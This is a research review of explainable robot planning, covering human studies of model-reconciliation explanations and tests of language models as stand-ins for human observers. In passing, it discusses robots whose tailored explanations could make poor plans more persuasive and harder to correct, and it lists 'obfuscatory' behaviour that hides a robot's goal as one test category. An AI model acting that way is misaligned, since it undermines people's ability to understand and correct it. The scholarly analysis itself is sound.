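*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a robot that has to put a book on a shelf. In the first camera image, objects near the robot's gripper can look as if the robot is holding them. A model that interprets images and text often infers that the robot has the book, so it plans to go to the shelf and put the book down. Anyone in the room can see that the gripper is empty. If the robot explained that it was going to the shelf because it had the book, it would describe its model of the situation accurately but misinform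 the user.

The researchers' own system, RoVLaP, allows for both possibilities. It tries to put the book on the shelf, then goes to the book, picks it up and tries again, which works whether or not it was holding the book at the start. This solves the task but creates a new puzzle for an observer, who sees a robot trying to put down a book it doesn't have. The observer doesn't know that the robot is unsure whether it is holding the book, and a planning model with a single starting state cannot represent that uncertainty.

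A robot can't easily find out how often it is wrong. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* measures the error in a robot's record of objects, and notes that a robot with an inaccurate record may misinform people. But the paper calculates this error only in simulation, where the true position of every object is known.

The robot's reasoning can be at fault too. Krarup and colleagues mention experts who challenge a plan because they know how to improve it. The planner may have settled for a plan that isn't the best, in which case it should answer the expert's question with a better one. In *Bridging the Gap*, the system could adopt the user's alternative if it was at least as good as the system's own plan.

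Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2024), in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, propose explanations based on the robot's assessment of its own proficiency. These could warn users when the robot is likely to be wrong. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, want robots to add explanations to their own knowledge once people have validated them.

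But people's agreement may be poor evidence that the robot is right. Sakai and Nagai describe a common belief that robots don't lie and their knowledge is always correct. Someone who believes this might accept an explanation that contradicts what they can see. The robot would then store its mistake as confirmed by a human.

### Finding out which gap matters most

The human studies in this area can't show which kind of gap is most common in practice, because each largely determined in advance what its participants would lack. Krarup's participants already knew the planning models, the Sokoban players had to discover a hidden rule, and Soni's group taught people the false beliefs that its explanations then corrected.

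A better test would give people ordinary tasks and wait until the robot's behaviour puzzled them. Researchers could then check whether each person knew the relevant facts, could recognise the situations the robot's terms describe, and could work out what follows when given all the facts. They could also randomly assign people to hear the missing facts in the robot's terms, hear the same facts in everyday terms, or see what would happen if the robot did what they expected.

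If missing facts are the main problem, the plain corrections should work about as well as anything else, and people who already know the facts should rarely be puzzled. If the problem is vocabulary, everyday terms should help much more than the robot's terms. If the problem is reasoning, people should be puzzled even when they know everything relevant, and more often by longer plans that involve no additional facts. Seeing the consequences of their own suggestion should then help them most.

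Researchers would also need an independent record of the scene to count how often the person was right and the robot wrong. They would have to follow the same people for months, because the drilling project suggests the balance changes as users get to know a system.

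## Whether explanations built on a user model work for real people

In the formal methods, an explanation succeeds when it makes the agent's plan the best one in the estimated observer model. With a real person, success also depends on whether people respond to differences between the agent's model and their own as the methods assume. Even if they do, estimating the observer's model is worthwhile only if it produces better explanations than the agent could give without it.

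### What counts as working

Researchers have tested explanations with several measures, which don't always agree:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the agent | People say or draw what the agent will do in a new situation | People may copy a similar case |
| Judging a plan | People say whether a plan is the best one, or which steps are wrong | If most plans are good, always answering "good" scores well |
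| Effort | People rate mental demand, time pressure and frustration | People spend little effort on an explanation they ignore |
| Satisfaction | People rate the explanation | People don't know what they have missed |
| Trust | People rate their trust, or researchers record whether they follow advice | Trust in a faulty agent looks like success |

Researchers have to infer an observer's model from what people say and do. Kopecka and Such asked people what explanations they would expect from a robot, which reveals the abilities they assume it has. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, a 2025 paper, 70 people tried to identify what had caused an agent to act wrongly in a cooking game, 37 with an explanation and 33 without. In the warehouse study, people labelled each of the robot's steps as explicable or not. Each method covers only the part of the observer's model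 that the task involves. For example, someone who judges one route correctly may still be wrong about the corridors it avoids.

Satisfaction is easy to measure but says little about understanding. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people choose the best age for fictional Americans to claim their state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. A third of the participants also received an informative explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third received an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. Everyone then solved ten new cases without help:

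| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 2.52 years |

People with informative explanations did significantly better than those with empty ones (p = 0.0025), but both groups were equally satisfied with the program that explained the answers, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The advantage of informative explanations over no explanation was less certain, since the difference in error was not significant (p = 0.07), although the difference in accuracy-based bonuses was (p = 0.036).

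Shymanski and her or his co-authors

 also found that people who did well in the test gave higher ratings to the practice session and to the explanations' usefulness. A good rating may therefore reflect a person's success rather than the quality of the explanation.

Earlier studies that Shymanski and colleagues review suggest other reasons why people can be satisfied without understanding. In Ellen Langer's experiments, people accepted an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience, apparently because they had no reason to examine it. In another study, people who had received inadequate explanations rated their understanding lower after a test showed them what they didn't know. The kitchen robot's user could be content to hear about the ice and only later notice that the trip past the refrigerator still makes no sense.

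### People explaining a route to a teammate

Two studies by Chakraborti and colleagues in 2018 tested whether people explain plans by correcting someone's model, and whether they understand such corrections. Both used the rescue scenario, in which a robot inside a damaged building has a current map and its commander outside has an old one.

In one study, 22 people played the robot. Each saw 12 planned routes on the true map, next to a teammate's map that showed some rubble in the wrong places. They had to convince the teammate that each route would work and was the best by marking changes on the teammate's map. Ten of the participants also had to use as little information as possible. The researchers then sorted the explanations into the formal kinds.

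The 12 people without a length limit mostly marked every difference, which is a model patch. The 10 who had to be brief mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Few people in either group gave a plan patch, a type of explanation that can leave the teammate believing a better route exists.

Chakraborti's group had expected people to leave out irrelevant differences without being told to. They suggest that people didn't because the maps contained few differences and there was no time pressure. People therefore seem to shorten explanations only when a full one would take too much time or effort. A minimal explanation may suit a rescue robot with a poor radio link better than a kitchen robot with time to talk.

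Many participants doubted that map corrections were enough. In both groups, more people agreed that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many in the group without a limit added written comments. Some compared the route's cost with that of particular alternatives. Some explanations also left out changes that the teammate could infer from watching the robot. For example, if the robot drives through a corridor blocked on the teammate's map, the teammate can work out that the rubble has gone.

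The study is weak evidence that people naturally explain plans by correcting the listener's model, because the researchers had shown participants how to annotate a map and asked them to do so. Participants could also see the teammate's map, so they didn't have to estimate what the teammate believed, as a real robot must.

### People judging a robot's route

In the other study, 27 people played the commander. They saw an old map and the robot's proposed route, and had to say whether the route was optimal or merely workable. If they were unsure, they could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or pass. The points determined a bonus of up to $10:

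| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Judging the route correctly | +50 |
| Judging it wrongly | −20 |
| Asking for an explanation | −5 |
| Passing | 0 |
| Accepting an impossible route | −400 |

None of the routes was actually impossible, but the participants didn't know that.

Each person judged routes on 12 maps. On six of them, the robot proposed its own best route and explained it with a model patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation, chosen at random. On the other six, it could instead propose a route that was best on the participant's map, or a compromise between the two routes.

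People who asked for an explanation mostly judged the route correctly afterwards. But "optimal" was the right answer after every model patch and every minimally complete explanation, so someone who always gave that answer would have done just as well there. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), the plan patch didn't prove the route optimal. People mostly judged these more informative cases correctly too, which suggests they were using the corrections and not just trusting the robot.

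Participants' requests for explanations fit model reconciliation less well. Under the theory, people should ask whenever the route is suboptimal on their own map and never when it is optimal. About 40% of the time when the route looked suboptimal, participants didn't ask, and they asked about a third of the time when it was optimal.

The points scheme explains many of the unnecessary requests. A wrong answer scored 70 points less than a right one, so requesting an explanation, which took away five points, raised the expected score if it increased the chance of a right answer by more than about seven percentage points. Someone who asked on every map and judged every route correctly would still score 540, enough for the full bonus. People also knew that their map might be out of date, so even a route that looked perfect could have been impossible. The formal theory does not account for this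 doubt, because it assumes that observers fully believe their own model.

The missing requests for an explanation are harder to interpret. Chakraborti's group thinks people probably failed to notice the shorter route on their own map. But some may have noticed it, guessed that the robot knew about an obstacle, and so corrected their model without an explanation.

In the first version of the paper, Chakraborti and colleagues report how often each person asked about routes that looked suboptimal. The participants seemed to fall into two clusters, one of cautious people who asked nearly every time and one of people more willing to take a chance. The researchers conclude that a robot should learn from each user how to weigh explanations against unexpected behaviour. The study had only 27 participants, so the clusters could be due to chance. They may also reflect attitudes to losing 400 points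 more than a general desire for explanations.

The compromise between the robot's best plan and the plan people expected needed a shorter explanation than the best plan, with fewer corrections. People still asked about the compromise roughly as often as the best plan, because both looked suboptimal to them.

These figures need some caution. The first version mentions 382 cases in which the route needed explaining, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have produced at most 324. The later version leaves out the counts, the cost table and the clusters.

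### How far the map studies go

Sarwar still cites these studies as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans to people. The studies show that people can use corrections to a map to judge a route. But nobody received an explanation that ignored their map, such as the purpose of each step or the robot's whole map, so the studies can't show whether corrections work better than other explanations. They also had no group without access to explanations, and the people who asked for one may have differed from those who didn't.

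The samples were small and consisted mostly of young men. The participants who played the robot were students at one university. The researchers gave each participant an outdated map, so the robot knew exactly what that participant believed about the building. Chakraborti's group defends this as realistic for rescue teams, which may all start from the same blueprint. Besch and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a robot that assists someone at home.

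The studies also tested only differences in the map, and maps are unusually easy models to correct. People can see a blocked corridor and trace a way around it. They can't see that tucking a robot's arm lowers its torso, and may find this much harder to understand, although the algorithm treats both as changes to a list of features.

### Explaining during the task

A person can also fail to use a correct explanation because it comes all at once. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, have the robot split its explanation into parts and give each part just before the observer needs it. In the strictest version, the parts have to satisfy

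$$\text{Prefix}(\pi^*, t_k - 1) = \text{Prefix}(\pi_{E_{k-1}}, t_k - 1)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the robot's plan, $t_k$ is the step before which the robot gives part $k$ of the explanation, and $\pi_{E_{k-1}}$ is the plan the observer expects after hearing all the earlier parts. $\text{Prefix}(\pi, t)$ means the first $t$ actions of a plan. The equation means that the observer expects every action the robot takes before the next part of the explanation. Later parts also mustn't make earlier actions look wrong again. A second version applies only to the next action, and a third allows any of several equally good plans the observer might have in mind.

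The researchers recruited 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to supervise a simulated Mars rover. The instructions left out some facts, including the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants decided whether each of the rover's 30 actions was questionable while solving spatial puzzles. Two of the actions were random and actually wrong.

| When the rover explained | Corrections in total | Correct judgements | Actions questioned |
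|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 5 | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| In parts, at arbitrary times | 5 | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| In parts, to match the plan so far | 6 | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| In parts, to match the next action | 5 | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| In parts, to match any best plan | 3 | 87.2% | 4.9 |

The three timed versions did significantly better than the other two and lowered overall workload, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. Splitting the explanation at arbitrary times gave worse results than explaining everything at the start, so splitting alone didn't produce the benefit. The version with six corrections worked about as well as the one with three, which means the benefit didn't depend on saying less either.

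However, the analysis kept only the 94 people who had identified both of the wrong actions. It therefore shows that well-timed explanations stop attentive people from questioning good actions, but it can't show whether the explanations also make people overlook wrong ones, because it excluded anyone who did.

### Choosing the order

The order of the corrections can matter even when their content stays the same. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which Amy suggests going to an outlet. Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and only then that the shops are closed for a holiday. By that point, Amy has become more and more committed to a plan she has to abandon.

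To avoid this, the agent looks for the order that takes the least mental effort. It adds up the effort of each correction:

$$\min \sum_i \rho(M_i, M_{i+1}), \qquad \rho(M, M') = \sum_j \theta_j \psi_j(M, M')$$

$M_i$ is the listener's model before correction $i$, and $M_{i+1}$ is the model after it. Each feature $\psi_j$ measures one kind of change, such as how many actions differ in the listener's best plan. The weight $\theta_j$ is how much that kind of change matters, and the agent learns the weights from the order people choose when they explain something themselves.

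In a simulated earthquake, participants had to guide someone out of an office building by telling them about one hazard at a time. The method learned from 66 explanations and correctly predicted the order in 23 of 27 new ones. Changes to the listener's plan had large weights, which suggests people expect listeners to revise their plan after each piece of news instead of waiting until they have heard everything.

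The researchers then tested whether the learned order helps the listener. They recruited 163 people to escape from a damaged nuclear plant and analysed the responses of 87. Everyone heard which passages were dangerous, but in different orders:

| Order of the warnings | Found the right route | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52.5 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 | 58.4 |

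The difference in workload was statistically significant. The accuracy advantage over a random order is much less certain, as Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.25. The groups were also very unequal after the researchers discarded nearly half of the responses. The best-supported conclusion is that a good order makes an explanation easier to follow.

Both studies go beyond the original theory of model reconciliation, which treats an explanation as a set of corrections and doesn't specify when to give each one. They also show a benefit from modelling the observer, since arbitrary timing and random order ignore what the person expects at each moment. But the content of the explanations came from a comparison with the observer's model in every condition, so the studies don't show whether that comparison was necessary.

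### Explaining without a model of the observer

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. Its agents, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, act on explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. A full explanation gives every factor behind an action, whoever is listening. A contrastive explanation gives only the factors that favour the action over one alternative, which the researchers assumed the observer had in mind. The analysis covered 104 participants, who each received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and judged three situations for each agent.

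Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median ratings for the two agents were 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations and between 3 and 3.2 with full ones. But the medians with no explanation were 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation did significantly better than that. In two of the six situations, people given full explanations were less confident that the agent had acted correctly than people given none.

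The full explanations may have been too long or complicated. If so, an agent that can't tell what the observer is wondering about may do better to give no explanation than to give all its reasons. However, the agents in this study always acted correctly, so more trust was always better. People might have trusted an agent that gave no explanations just as much if it had made mistakes.

The evidence that contrastive explanations improve understanding is weaker. People who received them rated their own understanding significantly higher in only one of the six situations (p = 0.04). With six tests, at least one such result would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The study also didn't test understanding by asking people to predict what the agents would do next.

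The study also shows that an agent can leave out useful information when it guesses the foil. In one situation, the robot explained why it flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip, which would have been more useful to someone wondering why the robot flipped it at all. People preferred the full explanation here. The researchers recommend letting users name the foil themselves so that the agent doesn't have to guess.

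### Fitting explanations to different people

An agent that models its observers should be able to give different people different explanations. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from the study by Soni's group, which first taught people false beliefs and then had its robot correct them. More recent studies relied on differences that participants already had, and their results are less clear.

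Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, had people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each crossing, an assistant recommended a turn and explained why, using a sentence, a picture with the important areas highlighted, or a decision tree. About 30% of the recommendations were wrong. Participants had learned to recognise the faulty explanations, for instance by their mention of something irrelevant like the weather. The study could therefore distinguish justified trust from blind trust by measuring how often people followed bad advice.

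Thirty people first tried all three forms. They preferred sentences, and followed bad advice less often with sentences than with highlighted pictures. Decision trees were the least popular and took the longest to read, but people who used them made the fewest consecutive mistakes. People didn't perform best with the form they favoured, so giving them the explanations they like doesn't necessarily help them.

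The researchers then built an assistant that chooses the form for each person with the probabilities

$$\vec{d}_B = \lambda\, \vec{d}_P + (1 - \lambda)\, \vec{d}_T$$

where $\vec{d}_P$ favours the forms the person has rated well and $\vec{d}_T$ favours those with which they have made few mistakes. A neural network predicts which way the person will turn. If it expects the right turn, the assistant gives more weight to the person's preferences, and if it expects a mistake, it gives more weight to their performance.

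Sixty people compared this balanced assistant with one of four others:

| Compared with | Result for the balanced assistant |
|---|---|
| A random choice of form | People followed less bad advice and felt it suited them better |
| The form each person prefers | People followed less bad advice and took shorter routes, but gave less positive feedback along the way |
| The form each person performs best with | No significant difference in preference |
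| Sentences for everyone | No significant difference in performance or preference |

Personalising the form of explanation helped people more than choosing it at random, but there was no sign that it helped more than giving everyone the same well-chosen form. Silva and colleagues argue that personalising could still save designers from finding out which form is best. The study doesn't quite support this, because the neural network had been trained partly on data from the first 30 people. A comparison with so few people could also miss a real difference in either direction.

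The assistant's model of the person also differs from an observer's model in the planning sense. It predicts the person's next turn, not their beliefs about the assistant, and the personalisation changes an explanation's form but not its facts. The null result therefore isn't evidence against correcting a person's specific mistaken beliefs.

Adapting an explanation to a person's profession has produced mixed results. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, describe a system that tells a language model how detailed, formal and structured its explanation of a plan should be. The choice depends on the user's profile and on estimates of their attention and understanding. In a study with 32 people, participants rated an explanation written for their profile, then chose the settings they preferred and rated a new version:

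| Group | Ratings that rose | Unchanged | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 AI experts | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| 13 non-experts | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 experts in finance or management | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Even when people chose the settings themselves, they often weren't pleased with the new explanation, possibly because the settings didn't have the intended effect. Of the 19 people who received an explanation meant to be detailed, 12 described it as a summary. The study had no group that received a standard explanation twice, and it didn't test the estimates of attention and understanding, so it provides little evidence about whether the system's user model is useful.

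*ELI-Why* (2025) found a similar problem with explanations that GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote for three levels of education. People acting as teachers recognised the intended level only about half the time, compared with a third by chance. If readers often can't tell which audience an explanation is for, a comparison of tailored and uniform versions may find no difference even if good tailoring would help.

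People differ in which explanations help them. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), short explanations by human experts helped learners who had started out well, but this result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs confirmation. Longer explanations generated with a language model received high ratings from a language model but gave learners no advantage over working alone.

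Personalisation can also make an explanation more convincing than it should be. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) summarises an experiment in which 94 people read generic or personalised explanations of film recommendations. People responded well to both kinds, and personalising made explanations seem more effective when the recommended film was less relevant to the person. A poor film recommendation does little harm, but a robot that became more persuasive when its plan was a poor fit would be harder to correct.

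A fair test of an observer model would keep the form of the explanation constant and vary only whether the agent chose the facts based on what the person believes. It should also include some wrong plans and test what people can predict afterwards. For robots that remember their users, the same people would have to come back weeks later. Gebellí and colleagues, whose robot keeps a record of what it has explained, left a user study for future work.

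## Whether language models can stand in for people in tests

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, especially if the same people have to come back over several months. Many researchers therefore use a simulator, a language model that reads the explanation and answers the questions a participant would answer. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a user study of two kinds of explanation with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the original study's conclusions, although the results varied between models and depended on settings such as the model's memory.

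A simulator is another estimated model of the observer, used by the researcher rather than the agent. If it differs from real observers, researchers may choose explanations that help the simulator but do little for people.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

In most tests with simulators, the simulator makes predictions. If an explanation has improved someone's understanding of a system, they should be better at predicting what the system will do in a new case. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this idea, called counterfactual simulatability, to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

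Chen and colleagues measure this with the precision of an explanation $e$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h_e(x') = o_{x'}]$$

$C^*$ is the set of changed questions for which the reader can infer an answer from the explanation. For each question $x'$, $h_e(x')$ is the answer the reader predicts and $o_{x'}$ is the answer the model gives. A second measure, generality, is higher when the changed questions differ more from one another, since an explanation that only helps with near copies of one question is of little use.

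In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly isn't. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations.

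Chen and colleagues also checked whether a language model could make the reader's predictions. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Kappa | Two people | A person and GPT-3 | A person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Which of two replies the model prefers | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

They concluded that GPT-4 could approximate people, and used it alone for the second task. But the people in this comparison, unlike ordinary readers, had passed a qualification test and were told to decide which answer followed logically from the explanation. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could apply the same rules as trained annotators. The low agreement between people on the second task is another reason for caution, because a single simulator can't represent readers who draw different conclusions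 from the same explanation.

In this study, the readers always saw the explanation, so it is unclear how many answers they could have predicted without it. A two-phase protocol solves this problem. In the first phase, the observer sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the answer to the changed question. In the second, they also see the explanation and predict again. The usefulness of the explanation is the gain in accuracy:

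$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) trace this design to work by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) and by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020). A more recent measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain, builds on the same idea.

In one item from Hong and Roth's study, the original question is whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the model answers no. The changed question is whether they could if they were modified to have the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. In the first phase, a participant might expect a yes, because the change removes the obvious obstacle. The explanation in the second phase supports that guess by giving the different shapes and weights as a reason. But it also mentions that Oscars are awards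 and that the game would damage them, which would still be true after the change. Someone who reads the explanation carefully may be less sure than before.

### People and simulators on the same questions

Hong and Roth changed each StrategyQA question in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the versions, and the other four came from more controlled edits, such as replacing "all" with "some". Hong and Roth used two simulators, the weaker gpt-3.5-turbo and the stronger gpt-4.1. Explanations raised the weaker simulator's accuracy by about 0.30 on average and the stronger one's by about 0.15. The stronger simulator predicted more answers correctly without explanations, so it had less room to improve.

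They also tested 28 volunteers, all of them students and most of them frequent users of language models. This part of the study used 50 of the original questions, each with its seven changed versions, and explanations by GPT-4:

| How the question was changed | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by a language model (average of three) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| An "if" clause that reverses the situation | 0.36 | 0.40 |
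| Background facts added | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| A key term replaced | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| A word such as "all" made weaker or stronger | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| All questions | 0.614 | 0.634 |

With 350 changed questions, the overall gain of 0.02 amounts to about seven more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. Participants also always saw the explanation on their second look at a question, so some of the gain may come from having more time to think.

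Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations made people feel that they understood the model, but hardly improved their predictions. Judging by the reasons participants wrote down, explanations helped when they named a criterion that also applied to the changed question, but some participants dropped a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's answer. A study that used only simulators and measured only accuracy would have missed this false confidence.

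The gains for simulators and people are not directly comparable. The simulators could decline to make a prediction, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to guess. An explanation could therefore raise a simulator's score just by making it more willing to answer. A rough correction is to assume that the simulator would have been right half the time on the questions it declined. For GPT-4's explanations, averaged over both types of explanation and all seven kinds of change, this gives:

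| Who made the predictions | Gain as reported | Gain if declined questions count as coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| People (on the smaller set) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

These averages are approximate, partly because a few rows in the published tables give an accuracy higher than the share of questions answered, which is impossible. The correction roughly halves the simulators' gains, but these are still several times larger than the gain for people.

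On the questions that people also answered, the weaker simulator matched the human participant's prediction 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. The stronger simulator averaged about 57% agreement across the seven kinds of change in both phases. Random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time. Agreement was lowest on questions with an "if" clause, where the weaker simulator matched people only 35% of the time without explanations and 30% with them. If declined questions counted as disagreements, they would explain part of this low agreement.

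The simulator that predicted the model more accurately was no better at predicting people. A researcher who chose the more accurate of the two would have picked the one that agreed with people slightly less.

### Solving the task instead of using the explanation

A simulator may also score well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* using classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories. One classifier sorts short biographies by whether the person is a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The simulator receives some combination of the category names, examples of the classifier's decisions and explanations of those decisions, then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts.

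In half of these new texts, the classifier was wrong. A simulator that always gave the correct category would therefore score 0.5. But simulators that knew only the names of the categories scored above 0.7 on several datasets, with no examples or explanations. To reach 0.7, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves and that explanations change their predictions only slightly. They tested three kinds of explanation: concepts that the classifier seems to use, words that influenced its decision, and reasons in ordinary sentences. Explanations produced small gains with three of the four simulators, but the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the opposite pattern.

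Several other results fit this account. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed words such as "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the dentist, physician and surgeon texts. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator couldn't easily solve the task. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

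An obvious remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the simulator has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. *ConSim* (2025), the earlier protocol that Poché's group was re-testing, introduced this step. It also cautioned that simulated users are not a substitute for studies with real people.

But an explanation can reveal what the labels stand for. To demonstrate this, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that just names the predicted category. If the classifier chose Class 0, the explanation gives "surgeon" as the concept behind the decision. This gives the simulator no information about how the classifier works, but it scored higher than every real method of finding concepts. Removing the category names wouldn't fully solve the problem, because synonyms and related words can also reveal them.

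People can also take shortcuts. Someone asked to predict how a program will classify a film review may only decide whether the review is positive. But a simulator's shortcuts depend on what it has learned. Language models and text classifiers learn from similar material, so they may share mistakes that a person wouldn't make. A simulator may also have already learned the fact that an explanation is meant to supply. If it has learned that the Fetch robot must tuck its arm before driving, it won't treat the extra action as unexpected, and its answers can't show whether an explanation would help a person who finds it strange.

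Poché's group recommends five changes:

- Include more cases in which the classifier is wrong, because these show whether the simulator has learned how the classifier behaves.
- Compare every method with an explanation that only reveals the labels.
- Use several simulators, report their results separately, and prefer more capable ones.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size and statistical significance of the effects.
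- Use new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

These changes would make it clearer whether an explanation contains useful information about the classifier, but they wouldn't necessarily make the simulator more like a person. A more capable simulator may even be a worse substitute for an observer who knows little. The simulators in this study were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and didn't reason step by step before answering. Poché and colleagues don't claim that these simulators ignored the explanations entirely, and larger models might use them more.

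A test from June 2026 used a more capable simulator, GPT-5-mini, and found much larger gains. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small language models answer questions about short passages. They compared feature attributions, which identify the parts of the passage that influenced the answer, with rationales that the models wrote themselves. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions, the simulator saw the model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exact matches:

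| Explanation | Gain for the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential sentence or words, rephrased by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The step-by-step reasoning probably helped mainly because it contained information about the passage rather than about the model being predicted. When Hong and Roth gave the simulator reasoning from a different model than the one it had to predict, most of the gain remained. The Llama model's reasoning, for example, added 24.0 points when the simulator predicted that model and an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much, when it predicted the other two.

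In another case, the reasoning made the simulator's prediction worse. According to the reasoning, El Temür had supposedly poisoned a man named Kusala after a banquet with Tugh Temür. The next question was who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. Without the reasoning, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would answer "El Temür". With it, the simulator predicted that the model would find no answer in the passage, probably because the reasoning named a different victim. The reasoning helped the simulator with the question itself, but the model had missed the distinction between the two men.

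Hong and Roth also tried a second simulator, DeepSeek-R1, on one of the three models, and it too benefited most from step-by-step reasoning. No people took part, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely these results match human understanding. Agreement between two simulators is weak evidence about people, because both may use the same shortcut. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may also depend on the task, since in their January study it made little difference to the simulators whether the model wrote its answer or its reasons first.

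### Simulating someone who watches a robot

A robot could check a plan before carrying it out by asking a language model how the plan would look to the person watching. The language model, simulating that person, would then be the robot's estimated observer model. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in this role. They wrote 20 situations covering five settings and four kinds of behaviour: explicable, legible, predictable and obfuscatory (hiding the robot's goal). In one, a Fetch robot has to take a block to a place on either its left or its right. It picks up the block and takes a step to the left, and the question is whether this reveals its goal to the observer.

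GPT-4 did well at first. Its answers had much the same distribution as those of 100 people who read the same descriptions, and people generally agreed with the reasons it gave. This suggested that a robot could use GPT-4 to check its plans, although a similar distribution doesn't mean that GPT-4 and people got the same situations right.

Verma and colleagues then added a sentence saying that the observer couldn't see the robot. The right answer was now "can't say", because the observer had nothing to judge. GPT-4 gave this answer in only one of the 20 situations. It also did worse when the robot wore an uninformative label, such as "Not a Legible Agent". It seems to have judged the robot's behaviour from the full description, without considering what the observer knew.

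To see whether people make the same mistake, the researchers showed 20 participants videos of a real Fetch robot stepping to the left. With a clear view, 90% said that the movement revealed the goal. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% correctly answered "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that can interpret images reported that it couldn't see the robot in the blurred frames, but still got the question wrong.

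This comparison covers only one of the 20 situations. The participants also experienced the blurring themselves, which probably made the right answer more obvious than reading a sentence about someone else's view. A quarter of them still got it wrong, so a simulator that always answered correctly wouldn't match people either.

In another test, GPT-4's answers varied when the researchers asked it the same question ten times. But they used the setting that makes answers most random, so some of that inconsistency is only weak evidence of whether the model can reason about an observer.

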